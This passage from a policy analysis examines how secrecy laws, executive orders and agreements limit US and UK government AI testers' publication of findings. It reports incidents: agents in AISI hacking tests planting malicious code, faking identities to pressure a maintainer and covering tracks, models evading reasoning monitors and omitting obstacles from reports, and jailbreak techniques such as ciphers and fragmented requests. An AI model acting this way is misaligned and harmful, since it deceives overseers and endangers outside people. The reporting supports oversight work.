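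If the developer decides what counts as proprietary, the restriction in effect lets it block some of AISI's disclosures. AISI may need to leave out only a few technical details if it makes that decision itself.

Developers have sometimes told the public about test results themselves. After CAISI and AISI tested OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems in 2025, NIST (2025) referred readers to the two companies' blog posts for the improvements that followed. This could reflect an agreement that gives developers control over publication, or just an ordinary division of work in which the company that fixes a flaw explains the fix.

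The American executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), also makes the government's access to covered models subject to "use, and nondisclosure requirements" and to rules on confidentiality and intellectual property. A use requirement limits what officials may do with information they already have. For example, it might prevent the Commerce Department from basing an export ban on a test result.

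Many of the known agreements are not legally binding, but testers still can't freely disclose what they learn. Under English law, a person who receives confidential information can owe a duty of confidence without a contract if the circumstances make that duty clear. American officials who reveal a company's secrets can face criminal charges whether or not their agency signed an agreement. Testers who broke a promise of confidentiality would also risk losing access to the developer's next model.

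### Trade secrets and freedom of information

Freedom of information laws give the public a right to request government records, and their exemptions allow officials to refuse. These exemptions normally leave officials free to publish a record, but other laws can forbid it.

| Provision | What it covers | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| US Freedom of Information Act, Exemption 4 | Trade secrets, and confidential commercial information obtained from a person outside the federal government | The agency may refuse a request |
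| US law on cooperative research (15 U.S.C. § 3710a(c)(7)) | Confidential information from a research partner, and similar information that the joint research produces | The agency must protect the partner's information, and may protect the results for up to five years |
| US Trade Secrets Act (18 U.S.C. § 1905) | Companies' trade secrets, processes and operations, among other things | An official who discloses them without legal authority commits a crime |
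| UK Freedom of Information Act 2000, section 41 | Information from someone else, if releasing it would be an actionable breach of confidence | The authority may refuse, with no separate public-interest test |
| Same act, section 43 | Trade secrets, and information likely to harm someone's commercial interests if released | The authority may refuse if the public interest favours secrecy |
| Same act, section 24 | Information that the authority needs to withhold to safeguard national security | The authority may refuse if the public interest favours secrecy |

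A developer's incident log would probably fall under Exemption 4. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the US Supreme Court held that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. A log given to CAISI under such an assurance would meet both conditions.

Exemption 4 is less likely to protect a score that CAISI measured itself, because the exemption covers only information "obtained from a person". American courts have generally not applied it to information the government produces, unless releasing that information would reveal what a company supplied. Section 41 of the British act has a similar limit.

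The law most strongly protects from disclosure what a developer's staff tell testers about a problem, including when it first appeared and what the staff have tried. As a result, the fullest warnings are the hardest to make public. Testers have more freedom to describe a problem that they rediscover in their own experiments.

American law can also protect the testers' own results from disclosure when a federal laboratory and an outside partner work together under a cooperative research and development agreement. According to NIST's *Announcement*, CAISI has used this kind of agreement with OpenMined, a non-profit that makes software for secure computing between organisations. NIST called its 2024 arrangements with OpenAI and Anthropic memoranda of understanding, and the 2026 ones simply "agreements", so it is unclear whether the same law covers them. If it does, CAISI could withhold some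 results for five years, while Anthropic went from Mythos Preview to Mythos 5.2 in less than one year.

The Trade Secrets Act is more threatening to an individual tester, because an official convicted under it loses their job and faces up to a year in prison. The Act refers to a company's "operations", a term broad enough that a cautious government lawyer might apply it to an account of what AI agents had been doing inside a developer.

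In Britain, a minister can also keep information back by certifying that section 24 applies, though a tribunal can review the certificate. Section 23 gives absolute protection to information that comes from the intelligence agencies or relates to them. This could matter for cyber tests, because the National Cyber Security Centre is part of the intelligence agency GCHQ.

British authorities can often refuse even to confirm that they hold a record. Narayan gave commercial and security reasons for not telling Parliament about Grok, and sections 43 and 24 of the Freedom of Information Act protect those same interests.

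### Classified benchmarks and the unpublished framework

Under Executive Order 14409, the process for measuring a model's hacking ability is classified. The threshold for a covered frontier model is also classified, and officials share it with developers and researchers only "as appropriate", Axios reported in *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). An American tester who announced that a model had crossed the threshold could therefore be disclosing classified information, even if the developer had already described the same ability in a system card.

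The government can classify only information that it owns, produces or controls. Classification therefore does not prevent a developer's staff from publishing what they observed themselves, though it might prevent them from publishing the score that the NSA gave their model.

The order did not classify the voluntary framework, which sets the terms for developers that take part. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google commented on a draft, and the administration finished the framework by its deadline of 1 August. On 3 August a White House official told Axios that the framework was complete but would not describe its contents. The official added that the administration did not intend to "broadcast" something to everyone merely because it was unclassified.

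The next day, White House staff went through the framework with selected companies. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that those present agreed to the arrangement, while the public and much of the industry still did not know which models it covered. In Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), sources briefed on the meetings said that a covered model had to be closed, state of the art and a risk to national security, but that "state of the art" had no clear definition. A company outside the meetings could struggle to tell whether its next model was covered.

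According to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), it was also unclear whether any allied government could become a "trusted partner" with early access to models.

The framework is also supposed to contain the nondisclosure terms for government testing. While it stays unpublished, outsiders don't know what the testers have found or what they are allowed to disclose.

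### The Protect Democracy lawsuit

Protect Democracy, a non-profit that campaigns against authoritarian government, has tried to obtain the framework through the courts. On 7 August it sent its *Freedom of Information Act Request* (2026) to the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, with matching requests to the Treasury, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the White House science office. It asked for the framework's text, the names of the participating companies and the legal authority for the arrangement. It also asked about GOLD EAGLE, the clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities that the administration launched in July.

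The cyber director's office answered on 17 August that it would need more than 20 days because it had limited resources. Protect Democracy appealed two days later and sued all four bodies on 1 September.

In its *Complaint* (2026), Protect Democracy said it was not seeking classified information, the benchmarks or the threshold. It asked for a fast decision because developers release new models every few weeks or months, and each could pass through the review before anyone outside had read the rules. Its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) proposed that the agencies finish searching by 15 September and hand over the records, or justify withholding them, by 30 September. The group did not object to testing itself. In *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, Allen (2026) wrote on its behalf that frontier models should undergo rigorous tests.

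The White House science office had released 132 pages by 15 September, almost all of them blacked out. According to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026), they showed little except that Michael Kratsios, the office's director, and Ethan Klein, the US chief technology officer, had taken part in the discussions.

The two sides reached an agreement in September on producing documents, and Protect Democracy narrowed its request to four categories of record. But on 30 October the cyber director's office wrote that it would release nothing. The Information reported the refusal on 2 November in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

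The government had found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and withheld every page. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the index that came with the letter:

| Record | Pages | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July | 7 | 1 (national security), 3 (secrecy under another statute) and 5 (internal deliberation, legal advice and presidential communications) |
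| Draft executive order on AI security, dated 24 May | 7 | 5 |
| 28 messages telling AI companies which trusted partners could have early access, 25 June to 17 September | 46 | 1, 3 and 4 (confidential commercial information) |

The claim covering the lists of trusted partners looks stronger than some of the others. Those lists came from confidential customer lists that companies had given the government, and Exemption 4 protects that sort of information.

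The national security claim for the framework is harder to reconcile with the White House official's remark in August implying it was unclassified. Officials may have classified it later, or the remark may have been wrong. Executive Order 13526, the 2009 order on classification, allows an agency to classify a document after someone has requested it, but only document by document and with a senior official's involvement. The index, as Bot Mutiny describes it, does not show whether or when officials classified the framework.

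Exemption 5 is also hard to apply to a finished policy that officials had shown to companies. Courts have usually been reluctant to let agencies treat the rules they apply as internal deliberation, although the separate privilege for presidential communications can cover final documents.

For Exemption 3, the government relied on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which shields technical information about cyber threats and defences that companies share with the government. Parts of the framework might qualify, but it is not obvious why all seven pages would.

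Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on any of these grounds by 6 November. The disputed records are rules and correspondence, not test results. If the government can keep a seven-page procedure secret, a journalist who asks for a worrying test result is unlikely to get it.

### Whom testers may warn

Publication is only one way to pass on a warning. Testers might also tell another agency, an allied government or a rival developer.

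Testers can share findings most easily with other government agencies. CAISI's agreements allow evaluators from across the American government to take part in tests, and several parts of the administration reportedly share the work of reviewing covered models. Agency staff can see classified results only if they have security clearance and a reason to see them. Limits on how findings may be used could also stop an agency from acting on information it was allowed to receive.

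AISI faces fewer formal barriers to sharing information within the British government because it is part of a government department. But it would still have to keep any promise to a developer about which officials could see the developer's material.

Allied governments have exchanged findings before. The AI Security Institute and its American counterpart have run joint tests, and in 2024 NIST announced that the two would work closely on feedback to OpenAI and Anthropic. When both governments test the same model with the developer's consent, they can compare results fairly easily.

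Sharing findings is harder when only one country's testers have tested the model. If American testers had found something alarming in Mythos 5.1 in August, they would probably have needed Anthropic's permission to give AISI the company's confidential information, and a formal decision by their own government to share anything classified. The White House was then trying to keep new models from AISI, so it might well have refused. The British government could also keep any warning it received secret, because British law protects confidential information provided by other states.

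Warning another developer is the most difficult kind of disclosure, because the recipient is a competitor. If CAISI learned from OpenAI that agents given a shared place to write had started passing each other exploits, Anthropic and Google would benefit from knowing. But the details could reveal how OpenAI trains its models. Testers could instead send every developer a general warning that didn't name the company, though with so few frontier developers, the others might guess which one it was.

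GOLD EAGLE could in principle carry such warnings, since the 2015 act protects companies that share information about cyber threats. But Protect Democracy points out in its complaint that outside evaluators cannot tell whether GOLD EAGLE accepts reports about incidents like the Hugging Face breach.

### Officials who want to speak

A tester may believe the public needs to know about a danger the government is keeping quiet. In the United States, the Whistleblower Protection Act forbids reprisals against most federal employees who disclose what they reasonably believe is "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". A model's ability to help a novice make a nerve agent might meet that standard, but a tendency to occasionally mislead users might not be specific enough.

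The act does not protect public disclosure of information that a statute specifically bars from release, or that an executive order keeps secret for reasons of defence or foreign affairs. An official who published a classified benchmark score would therefore have no protection, and one who revealed a trade secret might have none either. Either official could still take the concern to an inspector general or to the Office of Special Counsel, which handles whistleblowers' complaints. A separate, narrower law covers NSA employees and protects their reports to approved recipients, such as inspectors general and the congressional intelligence committees.

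British workers have similar protection under the Employment Rights Act 1996 if they reasonably believe that a disclosure is in the public interest and shows, for example, a danger to someone's health or safety. They must meet stricter conditions to go to the press than to tell their employer. The act voids any term in an agreement, including a confidentiality clause, that would prevent a protected disclosure.

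But the act does not protect a disclosure that is itself a crime. Under the Official Secrets Act 1989, a civil servant can go to prison for up to two years for a damaging disclosure about defence, intelligence or international relations, and there is no public-interest defence. An AISI employee could probably report a dangerous safeguard failure to a manager or a minister without much legal risk, but would need legal advice before telling a newspaper about a joint test with American intelligence.

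In both countries, these laws give an official much more protection for taking a warning to a more senior or independent part of the state than for making it public.

### The case for secrecy

A report on a weak safeguard can show readers how to get past it. AISI's best attacks on Anthropic's filters required expert staff, unprotected models and access to the filters' scores. Criminals have none of these, but a detailed report would save them the work of finding the attacks themselves. Some weapons tests also draw on secret knowledge, so publishing even the test questions could help someone build a weapon.

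Publishing a test can also make it unreliable. If the questions appear online, a later model may train on them and memorise the answers. A developer could also train its model to do well on those questions without changing its behaviour elsewhere, or tune it to score just below a published threshold. Secrecy also makes tests harder for models to recognise, which is valuable now that models so often suspect they are being tested.

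Testers also depend on what developers choose to tell them. Anthropic has shared its documented vulnerabilities with government testers, and few companies would do the same if they expected the details to reach the press. A warning can have severe consequences. In June the Commerce Department gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply with the directive that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline worldwide. After that, developers have good reason to ask, before sharing information, who will see it.

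Secrecy might increase the number of warnings that leave companies, because developers may tell testers more if testers promise not to publish it without permission. For illustration, suppose developers' staff make 100 internal findings. If testers published everything they heard, developers might tell them about 30, and both the government and the public would learn of those 30. If testers promised confidentiality, developers might tell them about 80 and agree to the publication of 10. The government would then learn of 50 more findings and the public of 20 fewer. Which outcome is better depends largely on what the government does with the extra 50.

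### Publishing more without publishing everything

An attack recipe usually becomes less dangerous once the developer has fixed the weakness. Software researchers often give a company a fixed period, commonly 90 days, before they publish a flaw. Testers could do the same with flaws in safeguards. OpenAI fixed the flaws that CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent within one business day, so secrecy was needed only briefly in that case. A dangerous ability is harder to fix, but testers can report that a model has one without explaining how to use it.

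Testers could limit the risk of gaming by withholding the questions, and still publish the model's name, the dates of the test, the kind of access they had and their main conclusions. The AI Security Institute has published conclusions drawn from many tests together, which the *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* describes as the institute's first public assessment of how the most advanced systems are developing. Trends are useful to policymakers, but a customer deciding whether to install a particular model needs the result for that model. Readers also can't check a conclusion without knowing the method behind it, so they have to trust the testers.

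The argument about attack recipes hardly applies to the American framework, since a procedure for reviewing models need not contain test questions or exploits. Protect Democracy argues that hiding the framework makes safety work harder. OpenAI and outside investigators published detailed accounts of the Hugging Face breach within about six weeks, so other researchers could start working on the problem. But those researchers still can't tell whether the federal review tests for the same failure, so they may duplicate its work or wrongly assume that someone else is covering the gap. Secret rules also make it hard for a company to show that officials have treated it worse than a rival.

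The worry about driving developers away is more serious in Britain than in the United States. Companies join the American framework partly to stay in the government's "good graces", according to a source quoted in Axios's *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), so they would probably put up with some publicity. AISI has less leverage, and an American company that disliked its reports could stop sending it models.

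Where results must stay secret, someone outside the testing agency could at least check them. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard for covered models and decides which models meet it, so nobody else with the right expertise can catch a mistake. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, act as outside assessors. These centres already have secure facilities and technical staff, and don't depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess. The federation also wants NIST to publish the criteria for becoming a trusted partner.

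An extra assessor would take time, which is scarce in a review of at most 30 days. The centres are also less independent of the government than of the companies. They already work for the agencies they would be checking, and the NSA sponsors one on the federation's list, at the Institute for Defense Analyses. Federal agencies would still make the final decision, and using a cleared assessor would not require anyone to publish the results. An assessor might correct a mistaken result or support a tester whose warning was not believed, but the warning would stay inside the government unless officials chose to release it.

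## What testers have published

Premise 5 concerns that choice. Testers who are free to describe a finding may still withhold it, either by choice or because their government tells them to. Comparing the number of tests CAISI and AISI have run with the number of reports they have published gives a rough idea of how often this happens.

### CAISI's reports on American and Chinese models

CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, but few seem to have led to a public report. In a letter about the centre's work, Senator Budd's office (2026) cited two reports, both on models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. AISI's list of its posts also includes two joint reports from late 2024 on American models, OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

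| Origin of the models | Known reports by May 2026 | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 2, both joint with AISI | November and December 2024 |
| China | 2 | September 2025 and May 2026 |

The four reports amount to fewer than one for every ten of the more than 40 evaluations. This ratio is rough, because CAISI may have published other reports, and the September 2025 report covered several models and so may account for several evaluations. But even with twice as many reports, the ratio would be below one in five.

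Both known reports published since the Trump administration reorganised the centre in 2025 are about Chinese models. One practical reason is that DeepSeek's models are open, so CAISI owes the company no confidentiality. Reports on Chinese models also suit American politicians. Budd praised CAISI for publicly comparing Chinese models with American ones, and for revealing security weaknesses so that businesses could avoid "unsafe Chinese platforms".

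CAISI can't question DeepSeek's engineers, so these reports don't reveal internal findings. When CAISI's work with American developers has produced findings worth making public, the developer, rather than CAISI, has sometimes published them. For example, OpenAI described in detail the flaws CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent in 2025.

### The instruction to stop publishing

The Wall Street Journal revealed on 9 June 2026 that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while the government implemented Executive Order 14409. One of those officials was the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which relays the Journal's story.

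The Journal linked the instruction to growing concern that people could misuse models such as Anthropic's Mythos for cyber-attacks or biological weapons. That concern would justify leaving attack methods out of a report, and perhaps delaying some reports. It is a weaker reason to stop all reports, since many would contain nothing that helped an attacker.

Rivalry inside the government may also have played a part. Some officials thought the order gave a new group of agencies work that CAISI was already doing, and the Journal described the order as a win for Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. A White House spokeswoman, Liz Huston, told the newspaper only that numerous agencies were contributing to the President's AI agenda. The companies don't appear to have asked for the change, and OpenAI had called for a stronger CAISI the week before.

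Ted Budd, a Republican senator, wrote to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, on 26 June. He supported the National Security Agency's new role in testing, but asked the administration to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". He argued that open findings help researchers outside government and the developers who build on their work. Both CAISI reports he cited were about Chinese models, so his case for publication included no example of a public warning about an American one.

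At least one CAISI result came out after the instruction. In late July, AISI posted a joint assessment in which it and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3, a Chinese model, trailed the leading closed American models on hacking ability. That result was reassuring for the American government. Perhaps the pause did not cover Chinese models, or work that a foreign partner published.

Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped, according to an Associated Press story carried by ABC News on 8 November. By then, three months had passed since the administration finished its voluntary framework, and CAISI still wasn't publishing. The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre. Other parts of the order may still be incomplete, but nobody has announced a date or a condition for ending the pause.

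Some critics told the Associated Press that officials might alter or mute the centre's findings in deference to the industry, though the reporting doesn't include an example of this. Others thought working more closely with the White House could bring the centre more influence and money. Both views could be right, since a better-funded CAISI could find more problems and still publish none of them.

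### AISI's move from unnamed to named models

AISI had begun testing models before release by February 2024 and published its first technical results that May. According to its *Fourth progress report* (2024), those results came from tests of models already available to the public. The testers found that even basic "jailbreaks", or tricks for getting past a model's safeguards, worked on these models. AISI did not name the models, so customers couldn't tell whether they were using one. AISI also said it had tested a model before its release, but it gave no results and promised to share more "in due course".

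The first reports to name a model tested before release were the two that AISI and the American institute published jointly in November and December 2024. By October 2025 AISI had tested more than 30 models, but only two had been the subject of such a report. Others appeared in research papers or in developers' system cards. The next post in AISI's list to name an unreleased model it had tested is from 26 November 2025 and covers alignment tests of three Claude models, including an early version of Opus 4.5.

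AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, drew on two years of tests but described general trends rather than each model's results.

AISI named models more often in 2026. Its list contains about 40 posts from February to late October, and four name an American model in the title or summary: Claude Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Mythos 5. Some other posts name models in the text. Most of the others are about tools, methods, partnerships or combined results from many models. On 21 July, for instance, AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its tests of hacking ability.

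One of the July posts comes closest to the subject of internal use. AISI's Control Red Team had been attacking frontier AI companies' internal monitors, the systems that watch what models do. A government could learn a great deal from such work about whether a developer would notice its own models misbehaving. AISI presented the published material as early lessons and open problems. Whatever the team told each company about its own monitors has presumably stayed between the team and that company.

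### Before release for testers, after release for everyone else

The term "pre-deployment" describes when AISI runs a test. The public has usually had to wait until the model was on sale.

| Model | Release | AISI's named report | Days after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | 22 October 2024 | 19 November 2024 | 28 |
| o1 | 5 December 2024 | 18 December 2024 | 13 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 26 November 2025 | 2 |
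| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | 28 September 2026 | 25 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 November 2026 | 1 December 2026 | 14 |

In these five cases, testers published a median of 14 days after release, compared with ten days in the invented case. The newer version of Claude Mythos Preview comes closest to being an exception. AISI published the model's hacking results on 13 May 2026, when only selected partners could use Mythos models, four weeks before the general release of Fable 5.

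Testers have good reasons to wait until after launch to publish. An earlier report would reveal a product that the developer hasn't announced, and it might describe a version that customers never get. Testers who finish a few days before launch also need time to write. But a business that adopts a model in its first week has to decide without AISI's results, unless the developer includes them in the system card.

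### The tests of 25 to 28 July 2026

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes an accident during the institute's own testing. In late July, AISI was comparing a new cyber range with an existing one, using seven models in 122 runs. A cyber range is a simulated computer network that an AI agent has to break into to find, for example, a protected piece of data. According to the report, the testers gave the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers to measure what the models could do at their best, and both choices were common practice at the time.

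In ten of the runs, agents went beyond the range and acted against real people and organisations.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unauthorised actions | Unauthorised actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one of the maintainers to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. The maintainer rejected the code. AISI found no resulting harm, but noted that in several cases the outcome had depended on people being careful, and that harm had been only narrowly avoided.

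Mythos 5 misbehaved in 21% of its runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 3%, but these figures are poor estimates of how often either model misbehaves, because most of the actions came from one sustained effort by a single agent and the runs influenced one another. An agent left public messages on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, offering to work with other agents on the same challenge. It included instructions for reusing accounts it had created, and later agents found and used them. This resembles the message board inside OpenAI, and it happened because the internet gave otherwise separate agents a shared place to write.

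The design of the test contributed too. In some runs, mistakes in the instructions led the agent to believe it could solve the task only by going outside its limits. AISI also had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because it had not thought this necessary for models with alignment training. But these mistakes do not fully explain the behaviour, since some agents did the same when they had what they needed to solve the task properly. AISI could not say how likely the behaviour would be elsewhere, and it was not sure when the agent understood that its targets were real.

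The unauthorised actions started on 25 July. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security staff noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from, and the institute shut down all the runs within an hour. According to Cyber Daily, AISI published its account on 4 August, seven days after it discovered the problem and ten days after the problem began.

This was unusually quick, but few other test results come with the same pressure to publish. AISI was admitting to an incident of its own. It had to tell GitHub and other affected parties, and at least one maintainer had already seen the malicious code. A worrying score from an ordinary test has no visible effect outside the testing organisation, so a government can take its time over publishing it. AISI took longer to explain why Mythos 5 had behaved this way, publishing its analysis on 23 October, 87 days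 after the alert.

The report also did not warn anyone before release. By 4 August, OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 Sol, and selected American organisations had been able to use Mythos 5 since June. Neither company, however, sold its model in the configuration AISI tested. AISI made the finding itself, and neither developer is known to have told the institute beforehand that its model might do this.

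### The report of 1 December 2026

After July, AISI tightened its controls on internet access. Its next major hacking result came from a closed network called Zero Energy, its hardest cyber range so far. In April, Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete an earlier range called The Last Ones, a small and weakly defended network where AISI had planted a way in. Zero Energy had stronger defences and no planted route. AISI's Cyber and Autonomous Systems team wrote in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that the range tested whether a model could find and use an attack path by itself.

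The range imitates the office network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it with the security firm SpecterOps, and that the National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
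|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The much-quoted time of 5 hours and 18 minutes comes from GPT-6.2 Astra's best run, which cost about $50. A fault in AISI's equipment cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. Both Astra models did what AISI called "original and experimental security research", which it had not seen in its ranges before. They formed hypotheses, tested them and built their own tools.

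Twelve successes in twelve attempts are strong evidence of the model's ability, but they don't prove that it always succeeds. A model with a success rate of *p* succeeds twelve times in a row with probability *p*¹², which falls below 5% only when *p* is less than about 0.78. GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate on this range could therefore be anywhere from roughly 78% to 100%. The range shows little difference between the two Astra models except in speed and cost, and it will be little use for measuring whether the next model is better. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, had expected it to last much longer.

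Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes several limits of the test. AISI had disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so an ordinary customer would not get the same help. Automated defences were running, but no security staff were watching for an intruder, so the result doesn't show whether the models could avoid being caught. The network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users, so the models had less to search but also fewer ways in.

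A setup mistake also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended. They had no passwords, but in effect they started as an attacker who already has a foothold in the network. The test is therefore better evidence about moving through a network than about breaking into one from outside, and AISI plans to test the two separately. However, GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time or different prompts, and AISI regards the results as "a floor, not a ceiling" for what these models can do.

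AISI tested a version of GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, and OpenAI released the model on 17 November. AISI published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) on 1 December, 18 days after the test ended and two weeks after the release. GPT-6 Astra had been on sale for 89 days by then. AISI has not said when it tested that model on Zero Energy, so its result may have been recent or months old.

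SecureBio, a private organisation that works on biological risks, tested GPT-6.2 Astra in the same weeks and took about as long to publish. According to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), SecureBio got access on 26 October and sent OpenAI its first findings four days later. An early version of the model, tested without its outer filters, had rarely refused requests on a test about evading screening. SecureBio delivered its final report on 13 November and published a summary 19 days later, on 2 December. AISI's delay was therefore probably due more to the launch date and the work of writing up than to AISI being part of a government.

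In December, AISI also confirmed a warning OpenAI had given two weeks earlier, that GPT-6.2 Astra was dangerous in the wrong hands. In the system card on launch day, OpenAI had rated the model "Critical" for hacking, the top level on its own scale of dangerous abilities. One of the criteria is that a model, given only a broad goal, can devise and carry out a new attack on a well-defended target from beginning to end. AISI wrote that its results supported the rating. Independent confirmation is useful because outsiders would otherwise have to take the company's word for it, and the details of the test help defenders judge how much time they have.

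### Government results in system cards

A system card normally comes out on release day, so it can make a tester's findings public sooner than the tester's own report. But the developer decides which findings to include, how much space to give them and which earlier models to compare them with.

OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra runs to more than 70 pages. It has a section of about two pages on AISI's alignment tests and a shorter one on AISI's tests of how easily people can monitor the model. The public learned from this card that Astra had not sabotaged safety research in AISI's simulated AI company.

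AISI took longer to publish its hacking results in full. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), Astra sometimes attacked unrelated software projects in pre-release exercises where a second AI model simulated the whole environment, including the internet. Astra carried out these supply-chain attacks, which reach victims through software they rely on, more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5 did. Constantin gives the overall figure as 29.2% of simulations.

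AISI posted this on 28 September, 25 days after the release. Gooding had already described such attempts in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, an article on the model's launch, and reported that independent tests had also revealed "scope violations and monitoring gaps". People who followed the launch closely could therefore know about the behaviour in early September, but they had to wait for AISI to publish the detailed results and the full comparison with earlier models.

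Developers include unflattering results too. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, contains findings from AISI that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz filed under the heading "Misaligned! (As Found By UK AISI)". OpenAI also reported its own unwelcome findings. According to Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges in the card that both new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests and, in some tests, was better at evading a monitor that read its reasoning. At one stage, both models had become easier to jailbreak, and OpenAI adjusted which requests they refuse.

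OpenAI's staff made these findings internally, and outsiders learned of them on the day of release, or a little earlier if OpenAI had told its testers. The company published them itself, and nothing in the record suggests that this required a government test. The card doesn't show when staff first noticed each problem.

AISI may still improve what developers write, because a company that left out an embarrassing AISI result would risk AISI publishing it a few weeks later and readers wondering what else was missing. CAISI has had no such influence since June. If CAISI finds a serious problem in an American model and the developer's card omits it, the public has no other regular way to hear about it.

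### From test to publication

The table lists government findings on American models for which the public record gives at least part of the timing.

| Test | Finding | Publisher | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, ChatGPT Agent, summer 2025 | Two flaws that together let an attacker take over the agent about half the time | OpenAI | Less than two months after release |
| AISI, hacking tests with internet access, 25–28 July 2026 | 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs | AISI | 7 days after discovery |
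| AISI, GPT-6 Astra in a simulated AI company, before 3 September 2026 | No sabotage of safety research | OpenAI, in its system card | Not known; published on release day |
| AISI, GPT-6 Astra in simulated hacking tests, before 3 September 2026 | Supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of simulations | AISI | At least 25 days |
| AISI, GPT-6 Astra on Zero Energy, date not known | Compromised the network in all 11 completed runs | AISI | Not known; published 89 days after release |
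| AISI, GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy, 10–13 November 2026 | Compromised the network in all 12 runs | AISI | 18 days |

CAISI and AISI made all six findings in their own experiments. As far as the published accounts show, no developer's staff had passed any of them on to the testers. OpenAI already knew that both Astra models were very capable hackers, but it had said so publicly when it released them.

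## What governments and developers do with the results

Premise 6 holds if someone who can act on a warning does so. Developers usually respond first to what testers find, because they can retrain a model or block an attack within days without anyone's permission. Governments respond more slowly and less predictably.

### How developers respond

When OpenAI and Anthropic described their work with government testers in 2025, they focused mostly on the resulting fixes. AISI's reports on ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 led OpenAI to fix parts of the product, change how it enforced its policies and retrain some classifiers. OpenAI also corrected several configuration mistakes that let malicious content enter or leave the system without triggering moderation.

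By the end of that work, AISI could still find universal jailbreaks, which work on a wide range of forbidden requests. But finding one took sophisticated methods and triggered so many alerts that OpenAI would probably have banned an ordinary attacker before they found one.

Government testers attacked Anthropic's filters by hiding harmful requests in ciphers, splitting them into harmless-looking fragments and building a system that automatically improved its own attacks. Anthropic said it responded by improving its detection of disguised requests. Both companies had reason to present the work as a success, but the AI Security Institute welcomed their accounts on its website, so it presumably had no serious objections to them.

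In 2026 it was less clear whether the repairs worked. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that AISI found a jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had supplied for the test. Yellow's *GPT-5.5 Matches Claude Mythos On 32-Step Cyberattack, UK AISI Reports* adds that experts took six hours to develop the jailbreak, and that a configuration problem then prevented AISI from checking OpenAI's fix. This seems to be the gap that Charlie Maynard raised in Parliament in July.

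AISI tested the safeguards of the next model, GPT-5.6, in several rounds. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) acknowledges that AISI found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round, often within hours. Some let the model carry out long tasks such as developing exploits. OpenAI worked to reproduce and block each reported jailbreak before launch, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

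A developer can therefore respond to every report and still release a model with the same general weakness. The risk to the public is smaller than AISI's success rate suggests, because its testers, unlike a criminal, again had inside information about the safeguards.

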